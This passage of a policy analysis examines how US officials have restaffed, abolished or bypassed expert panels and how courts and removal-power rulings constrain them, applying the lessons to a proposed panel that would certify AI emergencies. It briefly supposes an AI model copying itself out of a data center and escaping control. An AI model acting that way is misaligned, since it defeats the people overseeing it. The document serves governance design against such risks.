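In January 2025, days into President Trump's second term, the administration fired every member of CASAC and of EPA's broader Science Advisory Board. The new administrator, Lee Zeldin, had not yet arrived at the agency, according to E&E News' *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board*. EPA said the firings were meant to reverse the boards' "politicization" under Biden.

CASAC's seats then stayed empty for more than thirteen months. A gap that long is tolerable for a limit that EPA reviews every five years, but an AI panel with no members for even a week could not certify an emergency during that week. An official who wanted to prevent a certification could therefore leave the seats empty instead of finding compliant experts.

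Zeldin named seven members on March 9, 2026, including Cox, who returned as chair. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) lists the others as two officials from state environmental agencies in Indiana and Texas, employees of the steelmaker Nucor and of Orion Engineered Carbons, a statistician, and an eye doctor. *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that none is an academic researcher, although academics usually fill most of the seats and many had been nominated.

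The eye doctor, Brian Joondeph, fills the seat that the Act reserves for a physician. Joselow (2026) reports in the New York Times that for fifty years that seat had gone to lung specialists, cardiologists and other doctors who had researched the harm from air pollution. The Act requires only "one physician", so the appointment meets that wording but does little for its apparent purpose.

The new committee has defenders. Zeldin said the two state officials would give the states a stronger voice. The National Association of Scholars' *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* calls Cox and the statistician, Stanley Young, eminent in their fields, but acknowledges that both have ties to the association. It also says the Biden administration's firing of Young from the Science Advisory Board in 2021 was of "dubious legality".

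The new Science Advisory Board, announced in April 2026, has 37 members, of whom 21 are academics and five represent industry, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026). Zeldin therefore included academics on this board but left them off the committee with the most direct role in setting air pollution limits.

### Why the limit is still 9

Changing the committee has not changed the limit so far. EPA first said it would replace the 2024 rule with a new one. In November 2025 it instead asked the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, which was already hearing a challenge to the 2024 rule, to strike that rule down. If the court had agreed, EPA would not have had to propose a new limit, take public comments or defend its reasons. On June 26, 2026, the court unanimously upheld the limit of 9.

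In July a court in California ordered EPA to identify, by February 6, 2027, the areas that exceed the limit, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). EPA started that process in October but said it did not think the limit should be implemented. The states and a group of business associations have asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The limit remained in force as of November 17, according to Jones's *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (2026).

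The limit of 9 has outlasted the committee that recommended it because EPA cannot undo a finished rule just by appointing new advisers. The vaccine committee's advice had no such protection, and an AI certification might not have it either, since a 45-day order could expire before a court heard the case.

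## The ways a panel can be remade, and how to judge the motive

Kennedy dismissed a whole committee and rewrote its charter, and Wheeler disbanded a group of specialists who helped another committee. Officials have other ways to change what a panel finds, and some attract much less attention. The table lists seven, each with a real case.

| Route | Case | How fast | How visible |
|---|---|---|---|
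| Dismissing everyone at once | Department of Homeland Security (DHS) committees, January 2025 | One day | High: the press had the story within two days |
| Letting terms lapse and choosing the successors | CDC's lead-poisoning committee, 2002 | Months or years, as seats open | Low: it looks like routine turnover |
| Changing who is eligible | EPA's 2017 bar on scientists who held its grants | Depends on how many members it disqualifies | Medium: the rule is public, its effect on the majority less obvious |
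| Rewriting the charter | ACIP, March 2026 | One signature, then a wait for new appointments | Medium: charters are public, but few people read them |
| Abolishing the panel | EPA's particle panel, October 2018 | One day | High: EPA issued a press release |
| Bypassing the panel | Childhood vaccine schedule, January 2026 | One month | Low until the decision comes out |
| Convening a hand-picked rival group | Energy Department's Climate Working Group, 2025 | About two months | Hidden for about four months |

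An official who wants a different finding from an AI panel in the middle of a crisis has to dismiss the members, abolish the panel or bypass it. A new charter or eligibility rule has little effect until someone fills the seats, so these changes suit an official who expects to want a particular finding next year.

### Choosing successors quietly

CDC has had an expert panel on childhood lead poisoning since the 1970s. In 2002, when a tighter federal standard was possible, the office of Tommy Thompson, then health secretary, rejected the researchers CDC staff had recommended for the panel. According to WebExhibits, the office appointed five people who were all likely to oppose a tighter standard. Susan Cummins, who chaired the panel from 1995 to 2000, said no health secretary had ever rejected such nominations before.

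Congressional staff then found that at least two of the five had financial ties to the lead industry. One of them, William Banner, was a toxicologist and the medical director of Oklahoma's poison control center, so his credentials looked suitable. A protest letter published by CSPI, a consumer group, complained that Thompson's office had also replaced most members of a second CDC committee, on environmental health. The new members included a vice president of the consulting firm Exponent who had been an expert witness for a utility company.

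Critics wrote these accounts. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Lead Poisoning Prevention Panel Influenced by Industry*, for example, treats the episode as industry interference. "Likely to oppose" is also only a forecast of how five people would vote. But the case shows that this route is hard to spot, because an outsider could not have noticed anything unusual without knowing whom CDC staff had recommended.

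### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board's work was probably the closest to that of an AI panel. It brought DHS officials and outside specialists together to investigate major hacking incidents. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it started the next year. According to Gizmodo, it investigated the Log4Shell software flaw, the hacking group Lapsus$ and the 2023 break-ins to Microsoft Exchange mailboxes. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the board opened an inquiry in late 2024 into Salt Typhoon, a China-backed hacking group that had broken into nine US telecommunications companies.

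On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, acting DHS secretary Benjamine Huffman sent a memo ending all current memberships on the department's advisory committees, "effective immediately". He wrote that he wanted to stop the misuse of resources and put national security first. Dismissed members were welcome to reapply. Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reports that the department's cyber review board lost its members from outside government.

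In Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), one dismissed member said that the Salt Typhoon review was still at an early stage and that the board had needed a few years to work out how to run an investigation. Moussouris, a former member, expected any replacements to have interview notes but otherwise to have to start from scratch.

*DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a post by a former adviser to two of the department's committees, calls the dismissals "based solely on politics" and predicts that the new committees will tell the department what it wants to hear. The post may prove right about the committees in general, but it is weak evidence that anyone wanted to stop the Salt Typhoon inquiry, because the memo covered every committee in the department and did not name the board, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely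 silent on dismissal*. The simplest reading is that the department dismissed the board's members as part of a general clear-out.

That is not very reassuring for an AI panel. A panel in the same department would have lost its outside members that day even if nobody in the new administration had thought about it, and an emergency could then have been missed without anyone intending it.

### The Climate Working Group

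In 2009 EPA formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The agency's authority to regulate those emissions under the Clean Air Act depends on that finding, so the finding works much like a certification. In 2025 the Trump administration wanted to repeal it.

In March 2025 the Energy Department created a Climate Working Group, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked its five members: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all of whom question mainstream climate science. Around the same time, the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The working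 group met in secret at least 18 times.

Emails that came out in court show that the department wanted the work for an EPA rulemaking. On April 19 a political appointee told the members that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to EPA's endangerment finding. Five days later the same office reported that EPA would "wait for this work and include it in its rulemaking". The quotations come from Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026). The fund was suing the department and chose the passages, but the government produced the emails. Timmer's *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal* (2026) adds that the members were advised to use private email accounts to limit public scrutiny.

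The members did have some independence. They say in their report that they agreed to write it only if no government official could edit it, and that the department kept its word. But Wright hardly needed to edit it, since he had picked five people whose views were already public. Some of the department's staff reviewed the draft and pointed out flaws that outside scientists later found too. Curry called several of these reviews "very useful" and said they led to fairly minor changes. Timmer reads the emails as showing that the group largely ignored the criticisms.

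The report came out in July 2025, along with EPA's proposal to repeal the finding. The report argued that warming caused by carbon dioxide "might be less damaging economically than commonly believed", and the proposal cited it 22 times. More than 85 scientists answered the report with a 459-page rebuttal. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which advise the government independently, concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009.

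In August the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under FACA. Their complaint (Environmental Defense Fund, 2025) objected to the group's secrecy and to its lack of any member who agreed with the scientific consensus. The department soon dissolved the group and argued that FACA had never applied, because the law exempts groups "assembled to exchange facts or information" with an official. Judge William Young rejected this argument in September in *Order* (2025). He held that the exemption covers loose gatherings, and that this was an organized group whose report gave policy advice. He refused to issue an emergency order against the government because the plaintiffs could still challenge any final rule that relied on the report.

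On January 30, 2026, Judge Young declared that the group had been an advisory committee and that the violations were "established as a matter of law", largely because the government had stopped answering the accusations and argued only that the case was moot since the group no longer existed. The judgment therefore gives little guidance on how one-sided a committee has to be before it breaks the fair balance rule. The judge was satisfied that releasing the records had repaired the harm done by secrecy, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, and he dismissed EPA from the case because there was no evidence that it had broken the act. He did not forbid the government to use the report.

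EPA repealed the endangerment finding two weeks later. In a footnote to the rule, quoted in Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*, the agency said it "is not relying" on the report, citing concerns that commenters had raised. Andrew Dessler, the climate scientist who led the rebuttal, thinks the agency "couldn't defend" the report in court. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) explains that EPA relied instead on legal arguments, mainly that the Clean Air Act does not cover pollution with global effects.

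The lawsuit and the scientists' criticism probably helped keep the rival group's work out of the final rule, but the finding was still revoked. An official who cannot get a rival AI finding accepted could likewise argue that the panel's finding never mattered under the statute.

### The Biden administration's dismissals at EPA

In March 2021 Regan, Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed all seven members of CASAC and 47 members of the broader Science Advisory Board, by National Review's count. EPA said he was correcting the previous administration's decisions, which had eliminated expert panels on air pollution and departed from the usual way of appointing members. It asked for nominations and encouraged the dismissed members to reapply. In June, a week before naming the new CASAC, EPA announced it would reconsider the December 2020 decision to keep the existing limits on particle pollution.

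Stanley Young, a statistician dismissed from the Science Advisory Board, sued EPA that October, and Cox, CASAC's dismissed chair, joined him. In their complaint in *Young v. EPA*, they called the dismissals an "unprecedented purge" that had replaced every industry representative with academics "financially beholden to EPA" for research grants. They said that five of CASAC's seven new members led EPA-funded research.

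Judge Timothy Kelly ruled for EPA on the CASAC claims in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022). He held that a committee with a scientific task can be fairly balanced if its members cover a range of scientific fields, and that it needs no seat for industry. He distinguished such a committee from a commission that was asked to recommend law-enforcement policy, which another judge had found unbalanced because all its members were law-enforcement officials.

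Kelly was not very concerned about the grants, because EPA is a major funder of environmental research and ethics rules already kept members out of matters that specially affected their own interests. He also found EPA's explanation adequate. He acknowledged that Regan might have picked only people who favored stricter regulation, but held that FACA permits this if their expertise is varied enough.

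In July 2024 an appeals court threw out Kelly's rulings on balance and on EPA's explanation because it found that the two scientists had not suffered the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Young v. EPA*. The court did not decide whether the rulings were right.

### Should a new government be able to choose its experts?

Officials of both parties have defended mass replacements, and there is a respectable argument behind them. It runs roughly as follows.

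1. Voters choose the government.
2. Officials answer to voters for what the government does.
3. An official who answers for a policy should be able to choose who advises on it.
4. Sitting experts can share a bias, and an official who cannot replace them is stuck with it.

When voters choose a government, they are mostly choosing a set of aims. An election can settle how much risk from AI the country will accept, but not whether a model copied itself out of a data center last night. A test like "could cause mass harm" combines a question of fact with a judgment about acceptable risk. Elected officials have a good claim to set the threshold of probability, but they can do that in the statute without also choosing who will read the evidence.

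The point about answering to voters is harder to dismiss. If a panel wrongly refuses to certify an emergency and people die, voters will blame the secretary, who had no legal power to act and perhaps no say over the panel. That seems unfair, and it is a drawback of making the panel's finding binding. But a secretary who picks the panel is not obviously more accountable. After a false alarm, the secretary could tell voters that the experts had found an emergency, and voters would struggle to tell whether the evidence or the choice of experts had produced that finding. When the panel only advises, the official can publicly overrule it and take the blame, as Tedros did over monkeypox.

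Choosing one's own advisers is reasonable when they only advise. Wright could have consulted the same five scientists openly, on a committee with people who disagreed with them. But Congress would create a certifying panel partly to stop the secretary from using emergency powers when the facts do not justify them, and the panel cannot do that if the secretary can swap its members. EPA already separates scientific review from policy advice to some extent. CASAC reviews science, while a different committee advises on clean-air policy, and EPA told Judge Kelly that 17 of that committee's 40 members had ties to industry. The argument from elections fits the policy committee much better than it fits CASAC.

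Shared bias is a problem. People with the same training and funders can make the same mistakes, and many of the people who know the most powerful AI models best work for the companies that build them. This is a reason to add people who disagree, or to tighten the rules on conflicts of interest. Replacing everyone with people from the other side leaves the panel just as uniform. According to Timmer, the Climate Working Group's members regarded most mainstream scientists as hopelessly biased. Even if they were right, a group of five people who all held that view was a poor remedy.

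A better version of the argument is that the last government stacked the panel first. Regan said something like this in 2021. So did Kennedy, when he complained about how long Biden's appointees would hold most of ACIP's seats, and so did EPA after it again dismissed both of its boards in January 2025, which Earthjustice condemned as a purge. If a new government had to keep a stacked panel, the first government to stack it would keep its advantage. But every new government can make this complaint, and if nobody checks whether it is true, the panel's majority will change with each change of party. An AI panel that worked this way would do little to constrain the secretary.

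### Signs that an official wanted a particular finding

Outsiders can rarely prove a motive, but they can look at what happened around the replacement.

Timing is the weakest sign of motive because agencies nearly always have some decision pending when they dismiss members. A stated preference for a result is much stronger evidence, though it may surface late. The climate emails became public about nine months after officials wrote them. Skipped screening is useful evidence because an official who wants better experts gives up less by advertising the seats and checking the applicants than one in a hurry for a result. Loss of expertise is fairly easy to check if the law or charter lists what members need to know.

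The most telling sign is a finding that changes while the evidence stays the same, but it is also the last to appear. In an AI emergency, it might appear only after the secretary has shut down a model or failed to do so.

The table applies these signs to three replacements. Its entry for EPA's first Trump-era changes also covers events after the 2017 rule, because the rule alone did not determine who sat on the committee in 2019.

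| Sign | ACIP, 2025 | EPA, 2017–2019 | EPA, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing before a pending decision | Yes: about two weeks before a meeting on COVID-19 vaccines | Partly: the 2017 rule was general, but Wheeler disbanded the particle panel in mid-review | Yes: EPA reopened the particle decision a week before naming members |
| Stated preferred result | Yes for COVID-19 vaccines: Kennedy had already changed the policy | No clear statement | Partly: EPA wanted to reconsider the limit but named no number |
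| Skipped screening | Yes: no public call for nominations | Alleged by EPA in 2021 | No: open call, 115 nominees |
| Loss of relevant expertise | Yes: six of fifteen members had meaningful vaccine experience | Yes: no epidemiologist in the particle review, by Bachmann's count | Not in science, but no industry representative |
| Changed finding without new evidence | Probably | Probably: dismissed experts read the same draft and disagreed | Unclear: the advice changed, but there were new studies |

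Kennedy's replacement of ACIP shows all five signs, though the last rests on inference. The changes at EPA from 2017 show fewer, and the best evidence in that case comes from comparing the two groups that read the same draft. Someone who thought the 2017 rule was a sincere attempt to keep grant money from influencing advice could accept everything in the EPA column except perhaps the lost expertise. An appeals court struck the rule down in 2020 because EPA had not adequately explained its break with past policy, so the ruling was more about the agency's reasons than its motives.

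Regan's replacement of CASAC looks better than either, but it is still open to criticism. He could have restored the specialist panel and waited for the members' terms to run out. Young and Cox argued in court that he had ignored such milder options. Kelly answered that Regan wanted to undo irregularities in how the old members had been chosen, so it made sense to start again. Regan reappointed two Trump-era members, but one of them, Frampton, had protested when Wheeler disbanded the particle panel, so his return is only modest evidence of openness to dissent.

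It seems likely that Regan both expected the new committee to favor a tighter limit and ran a fair search for qualified people. The signs don't help much in judging motive when both are true. EPA told the court that Regan had considered all 115 nominees for CASAC's seven seats. Even if only one in ten of them had shared his view of the limit, he would have had eleven people to choose from.

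## What courts can do about a stacked panel

A judge can rule against a stacked panel without working out the official's motives. On March 16, 2026, Judge Murphy suspended thirteen of Kennedy's appointments to the vaccine committee, mainly because too few of the new members knew about vaccines. He saw no need to decide whether Kennedy had improperly influenced the committee. But his order came 280 days after Kennedy dismissed the old members, and appeals judges have since questioned part of it.

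### What a challenger has to show

FACA does not itself give anyone a right to sue, so challengers sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets people ask a federal court to set aside an agency's decision. They face up to four tests.

1. They need standing, which means a concrete injury that the decision caused and that a court can repair.
2. They have to challenge a final agency action, meaning one that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences.
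3. They have to show that the action broke the law or that the agency did not reasonably explain it.
4. If they want help before the case ends, they also have to show that they will probably win, that waiting would do harm no later judgment could repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor an early order.

Stanley Young and Tony Cox, who sued over the Biden administration's dismissals at EPA, failed the first test on appeal.

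Two appeals rulings in 2020 established much of the law on membership cases. Both concerned EPA's 2017 rule barring grant holders from its committees. In Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler, a trial judge had dismissed the case because he saw no standard for measuring balance. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed and held that judges can enforce fair balance through the APA. The court said an agency may strike many balances, but a judge can ask whether the one it chose is fair in light of the committee's functions. It sent the case back without deciding whether the rule failed that test. In Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler, the appeals court in Washington, DC, struck the rule down because EPA had not adequately explained its change of policy.

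The EPA rule was easy to challenge in court in one respect, because it was a written, dated document that excluded a whole class of scientists, some of whom wanted to serve. Kennedy dismissed every member of ACIP and then appointed new ones in batches over almost nine months, without ever issuing a rule about who could join. Much of the dispute since has been about whether that difference matters.

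### The order of March 16, 2026

The medical groups that sued Kennedy argued that the new committee broke both parts of FACA's fair balance rule, because most members shared his views on vaccines and lacked the expertise for the job. Murphy based his ruling on the members' expertise, asking how many were equipped to do the committee's job, which is to recommend how Americans should use vaccines.

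Murphy took his standard largely from the government's own documents. Federal regulations say a technical committee should include people with experience relevant to its tasks. The charter then in force said members "shall be selected" from people with expertise in immunization, vaccine research or related fields. Murphy compared this list with the members' biographies on the committee's website.

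Murphy found no evidence that six of the fifteen members had any relevant vaccine experience. Three more had some, but in his view too little. They were an MIT professor of operations management with two recent papers on vaccines, a biochemist whose work on mRNA dated from the 1980s and 1990s, and an epidemiologist who had studied tuberculosis and other infections for more than twenty years. Two of the remaining six had joined in late February, after the medical groups asked for the order, and he assumed that they were qualified.

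Some of these calls are debatable. One could reasonably think an infectious-disease epidemiologist belongs on a vaccine committee. If all three borderline members counted, nine of the fifteen would have had relevant experience. Murphy acknowledged that better evidence about the members might exist, but the government had given him little beyond the website.

Murphy's second ground was the way Kennedy chose the members. The department's membership balance plan for ACIP set out how to find and screen candidates. Kennedy did not follow it and gave no reason, an omission that a judge can spot much more quickly than a member's lack of qualifications. Murphy held that this unexplained departure from the plan was probably unlawful in itself.

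The medical groups also had to show harm that a later judgment could not repair. They and their members had spent time and money responding to the new vaccine schedule, and they could not recover these losses because the government is generally immune from claims for damages. Murphy thought this was enough, but called it "a close call". An AI developer under a suspension order could make the same argument about lost sales, and its losses would probably be much larger.

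The medical groups wanted Murphy to stop the committee from meeting. The government said that if he found an imbalance, he should suspend only enough appointments to correct it. Murphy thought that picking out individuals would amount to choosing the committee himself. He stayed, or temporarily suspended, all thirteen appointments made before the groups filed their motion, along with every vote the new committee had taken. He also stayed the January 2026 cut to the childhood schedule because the department had bypassed the committee.

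He did not bring back the 17 dismissed members. The medical groups had never challenged the dismissals, only the replacements.

The judge also did not block Kennedy's May 2025 order on COVID-19 vaccines. If that order was only a step toward CDC's later changes, it was not final, so he could not review it. If it was final, CDC's later changes had probably replaced it, which left nothing to suspend. An official with 45-day emergency powers could exploit this by replacing each order before a judge ruled on it. Courts can still review short-lived acts that are likely to recur, but a developer would have to spend time arguing that this exception applies.

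### The government's appeal

The government appealed only the stay of the appointments. It left alone the stays of the votes and the schedule.

In *Reply Brief for Federal Defendants-Appellants*, the government's lawyers, Woodward and Zorn, argue that the medical groups have no standing because a committee's membership does not injure them. They say any injury comes from the CDC director's decision to adopt the result of a committee vote. They also distinguish the First Circuit's EPA case, in which scientists wanted seats they could not have, because the medical groups claim no right to a seat.

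In *Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellees*, the groups' lawyers, Oh, Barrett and colleagues, reply that anyone could have predicted the injury. They cite Suzanne Berman, a pediatrician in rural Appalachia who pays hundreds of dollars a dose to stock vaccines and was left with COVID-19 doses she could not get reimbursed for. At least twelve employees of the American Academy of Pediatrics spent many hours writing a separate vaccine schedule. The lawyers also argue that an unbalanced committee injures any group with a direct interest in its work, whether or not the group loses money.

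The groups seem to have the better case on the committee's three disputed votes, since CDC adopted all of them. The government's case is stronger on the January cut. O'Neill made most of those changes without the committee, so its membership can hardly have caused them.

The dispute over final agency action is harder to judge. The APA defines an agency action as a rule, order, license, sanction or form of relief, and Woodward and Zorn say an appointment is none of these. They also say nobody can name the date when the replacement of the committee became final. One of the groups' lawyers told Murphy in December 2025 that the facts were "developing every day".

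Oh and colleagues answer that the government raised this point too late. They also say that each appointment gave someone a legal right to vote, and that replacing the whole committee was a single decision even if Kennedy carried it out in stages. If courts could review only written rules, an agency could use appointments to do what it may not do by written rule. The government replies that a court can still review any final decision that relies on an unbalanced committee's advice.

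Woodward and Zorn also object to "résumé review". Their earlier *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) warned that Murphy's order offered "a template for judicial credentialing" of advisers across the government. They would let judges enforce only the outer limits of fair balance, for example when the list of members plainly contradicts the committee's charter. It is hard to see how a judge could tell that without reading résumés. Still, they have a point that Murphy often relied on a lack of evidence, even though the groups asking for the order had the burden of proof.

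The remedy may be the weakest part of the order. According to Woodward and Zorn, the groups cite no earlier case in which a court suspended individual appointments to fix a committee's balance. Murphy's stay covered members he had not found unqualified, and it left the committee unable to meet. Oh and colleagues say Kennedy can appoint a balanced committee at any time. But the government quotes one of the groups' lawyers, who said in an interview about any new appointments, "you can rest assured that we will act".

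Three appeals judges heard the case on October 6, 2026. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why the law allowed or justified blocking the appointees. He also found it hard to tell exactly what harm Murphy had meant to prevent. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that one judge could not tell what authority the order rested on.

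These doubts are more about the remedy than the committee's balance, which the government does not defend on appeal. The judges could therefore lift the stay of the appointments and still leave the fair-balance requirement enforceable in some other way. But questions at a hearing don't reliably predict the outcome, and Georgetown Law's list of the filings, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al*, showed no ruling as of October 23, 2026.

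### 280 days against 45

| Event | Date | Days since the dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy dismisses the committee | June 9, 2025 | 0 |
| Medical groups sue over COVID-19 vaccine advice | July 7, 2025 | 28 |
| They add a claim about the committee's membership | November 5, 2025 | 149 |
| They ask for an early order | January 26, 2026 | 231 |
| Murphy stays the appointments and votes | March 16, 2026 | 280 |
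| Appeals court hears the case | October 6, 2026 | 484 |

Suppose the secretary in the fifteen-member example restaffs the panel and gets a false certification the same day. If the new members renew the certification whenever an order expires, six 45-day orders will have expired by day 280, and the seventh will be ten days old.

Most of this delay came from the groups, which took 149 days to challenge the new membership and another 82 to ask for an early order. They may have needed some of that time to see how the new committee would vote, because its votes helped them show an injury. Murphy ruled 49 days after they asked, which is fast for a case of this size but longer than the first emergency order would last.

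Courts can move faster in a simpler case. The month after plaintiffs sued over the Energy Department's climate group, the judge ruled that FACA applied to it. But there was no emergency order, so the ruling did not immediately change anything.

The order that came after those 280 days was also only temporary. Murphy refused in May to pause the exchange of evidence during the appeal, according to Law360's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v. Kennedy et al*. In July the government was still asking him to put the case on hold. Its lawyers compared going ahead to pouring a foundation before the zoning board has approved the house (*Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay*, 2026).

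### What would let a court act faster

A charter could help by setting membership requirements that a judge can check quickly. "At least ten of the fifteen members must have spent three years testing advanced AI models or defending computer networks" is easier to enforce than "members shall collectively represent a balanced range of expertise". Even under the government's narrow reading of the law, a judge could act if a list of members plainly broke the first rule. The judge would not need secret evidence about the emergency, since members' careers are usually public.

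Because AI is a young field, a fixed list of qualifications could exclude the people who best understand next year's models.

A charter is also easy to rewrite. Kennedy signed a looser one fifteen days after Murphy relied on the old one. Murphy also relied on the federal requirement for membership balance plans, which had already ended in December 2025. Congress would therefore do better to put the qualifications in the statute that creates the panel.

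The same statute could settle some of the questions that slowed the ACIP case. It could require the official to publish a signed decision, with reasons and each member's qualifications, before any new member votes. It could declare that decision a final agency action, so nobody has to argue about when the restaffing was complete. Congress could also name one court to hear challenges and give it perhaps seven days to rule. The statute could state which appointments and votes that court may suspend, which would answer the kind of doubt Barron raised about Murphy's authority.

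Congress has less freedom over who may sue. The Supreme Court held in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) that a person cannot sue just because a law was broken, but must also have suffered a concrete injury. After a false alarm, a developer whose model the secretary has suspended can meet this test because it is losing money, and it can challenge the suspension order itself. The government accepts that courts may review final decisions that rely on an unbalanced committee.

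If a stacked panel fails to certify a real emergency, there may be no order to challenge. The people at risk have not yet been harmed, and a judge may find the danger too speculative. Dismissed panel members might sue, but Young and Cox's loss suggests they would struggle. A judge can suspend a false certification, but even a successful challenge to a refusal would achieve little, because suspending the members who refused does not produce a certification. It may leave the panel unable to vote, as happened to ACIP, and that outcome would suit an official who wanted no certification.

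Even if a court rules quickly, the fair balance requirement may also fail to stop a secretary from choosing members for their opinions. Judge Murphy and Judge Kelly, who first heard Young and Cox's case, both looked mainly at members' expertise. A panel of fifteen accomplished AI researchers, most of whom already thought the danger was exaggerated, would probably pass both judges' tests.

### Would FACA apply to a panel whose finding binds?

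FACA covers groups that give advice. The panel in the fifteen-member example can block the secretary's orders, so it would probably fall outside FACA unless Congress said otherwise.

Murphy raised a similar question about ACIP. In Kennedy v. Braidwood Management (2025), the Supreme Court dealt with a health task force whose recommendations also decide what insurers must cover. It treated the members as officers of the United States, whom the health secretary can remove. According to Woodward and Zorn, Murphy asked both sides whether that decision had taken ACIP out of FACA. The medical groups said no, because ACIP's recommendations trigger insurance coverage only after the CDC director adopts them. (Congress had exempted the task force from FACA by statute.)

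That answer protected the groups' claim about fair balance, but it weakened their claim about final agency action. If the committee only advises, the government can argue that choosing its members has no legal consequences. Woodward and Zorn made this argument on appeal and quoted the groups' description of ACIP as "a purely advisory committee".

If an AI panel's finding binds the secretary, a court is more likely to treat it as a final action that the court can review. But the challenger probably could not use FACA's fair balance rule, and would need another legal ground for challenging the panel's membership. Congress could provide one by writing a balance requirement into the panel's statute. It could instead keep the panel under FACA by making each certification take effect only when an official adopts it, but that official could then block a true certification by refusing to adopt it.

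## Choosing a legal form when the President can dismiss members

If an AI certifying panel's finding decides whether the government may shut down a company's model, Congress probably cannot prevent officials from restaffing the panel by making its members hard to fire. For more than a century, Congress protected members of boards such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, by allowing their removal only for cause. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held that the FTC's protection was unconstitutional, for reasons that apply to most boards with power over private companies.

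### How for-cause protection fell

The legal basis for these boards had been *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, two years into a seven-year term. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Roosevelt cited none of these. Humphrey soon died, his executor sued for back pay, and the Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC used no executive power, the power to carry out the law, because it mostly helped Congress and the courts by writing reports and hearing cases.

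In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's last two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, that other officials use it on his behalf, and that he cannot answer to voters for officials he cannot fire. Roberts cited a 1789 decision of the first Congress about department heads and *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a postmaster. Today's FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them for penalties. Roberts held that an agency carrying out Congress's instructions against private parties uses executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it".

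Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution's text does not settle how officials may be removed, and that Congress had built dozens of agencies on the old rule. She also warned that other safeguards fail without protection from dismissal. A President can get around a rule on party balance by firing everyone from the other party, and can cut any fixed term short. The FTC, designed for five members from both parties, was down to two Republicans.

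Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the result. He wrote that a company out of favor with the White House might survive one agency's investigation only to face a hostile rule from another. An AI developer in a dispute with the government would have the same worry about a panel that the President could restaff.

Roberts did not define the limits of executive power. He left open whether the President can dismiss members of special courts such as the Tax Court, or of bodies that only investigate and provide information to help Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) adds that the ruling does not settle who can dismiss "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects more lawsuits over which agencies the ruling covers.

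Writing for-cause protection into an AI statute anyway could leave the panel's power intact without the protection. When the Court finds such a clause unconstitutional, it usually strikes out the clause and leaves the rest of the law in force. The panel could then still certify emergencies, and the President could replace all fifteen members. Congress could provide that the secretary's emergency powers lapse if the members' protection does. That would prevent a restaffed panel from activating the powers, but nobody could then use them in a real emergency.

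### Why the Federal Reserve was different

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to leave in place an order that kept Lisa Cook in office as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while she sued. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an accusation of mortgage fraud. She denies the accusation, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). No President had fired a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

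The law lets the President remove a Fed governor only for cause. Roberts, now writing for the three *Slaughter* dissenters and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, held that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding, and that a social media post saying "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet those requirements.

Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the Fed's protection was unconstitutional, which the government had not claimed. Roberts answered him mainly with history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and kept both largely out of the President's control. The President appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Roberts concluded that the founders wanted to keep politicians away from monetary policy, and that the Fed continues their tradition.

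The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court may look for founding-era precedents before it allows other exceptions to the President's removal power, and it is hard to think of one for a panel that decides whether an AI has escaped control. Putting the panel inside the Fed probably wouldn't work. Roberts noted that the ruling does not suggest Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

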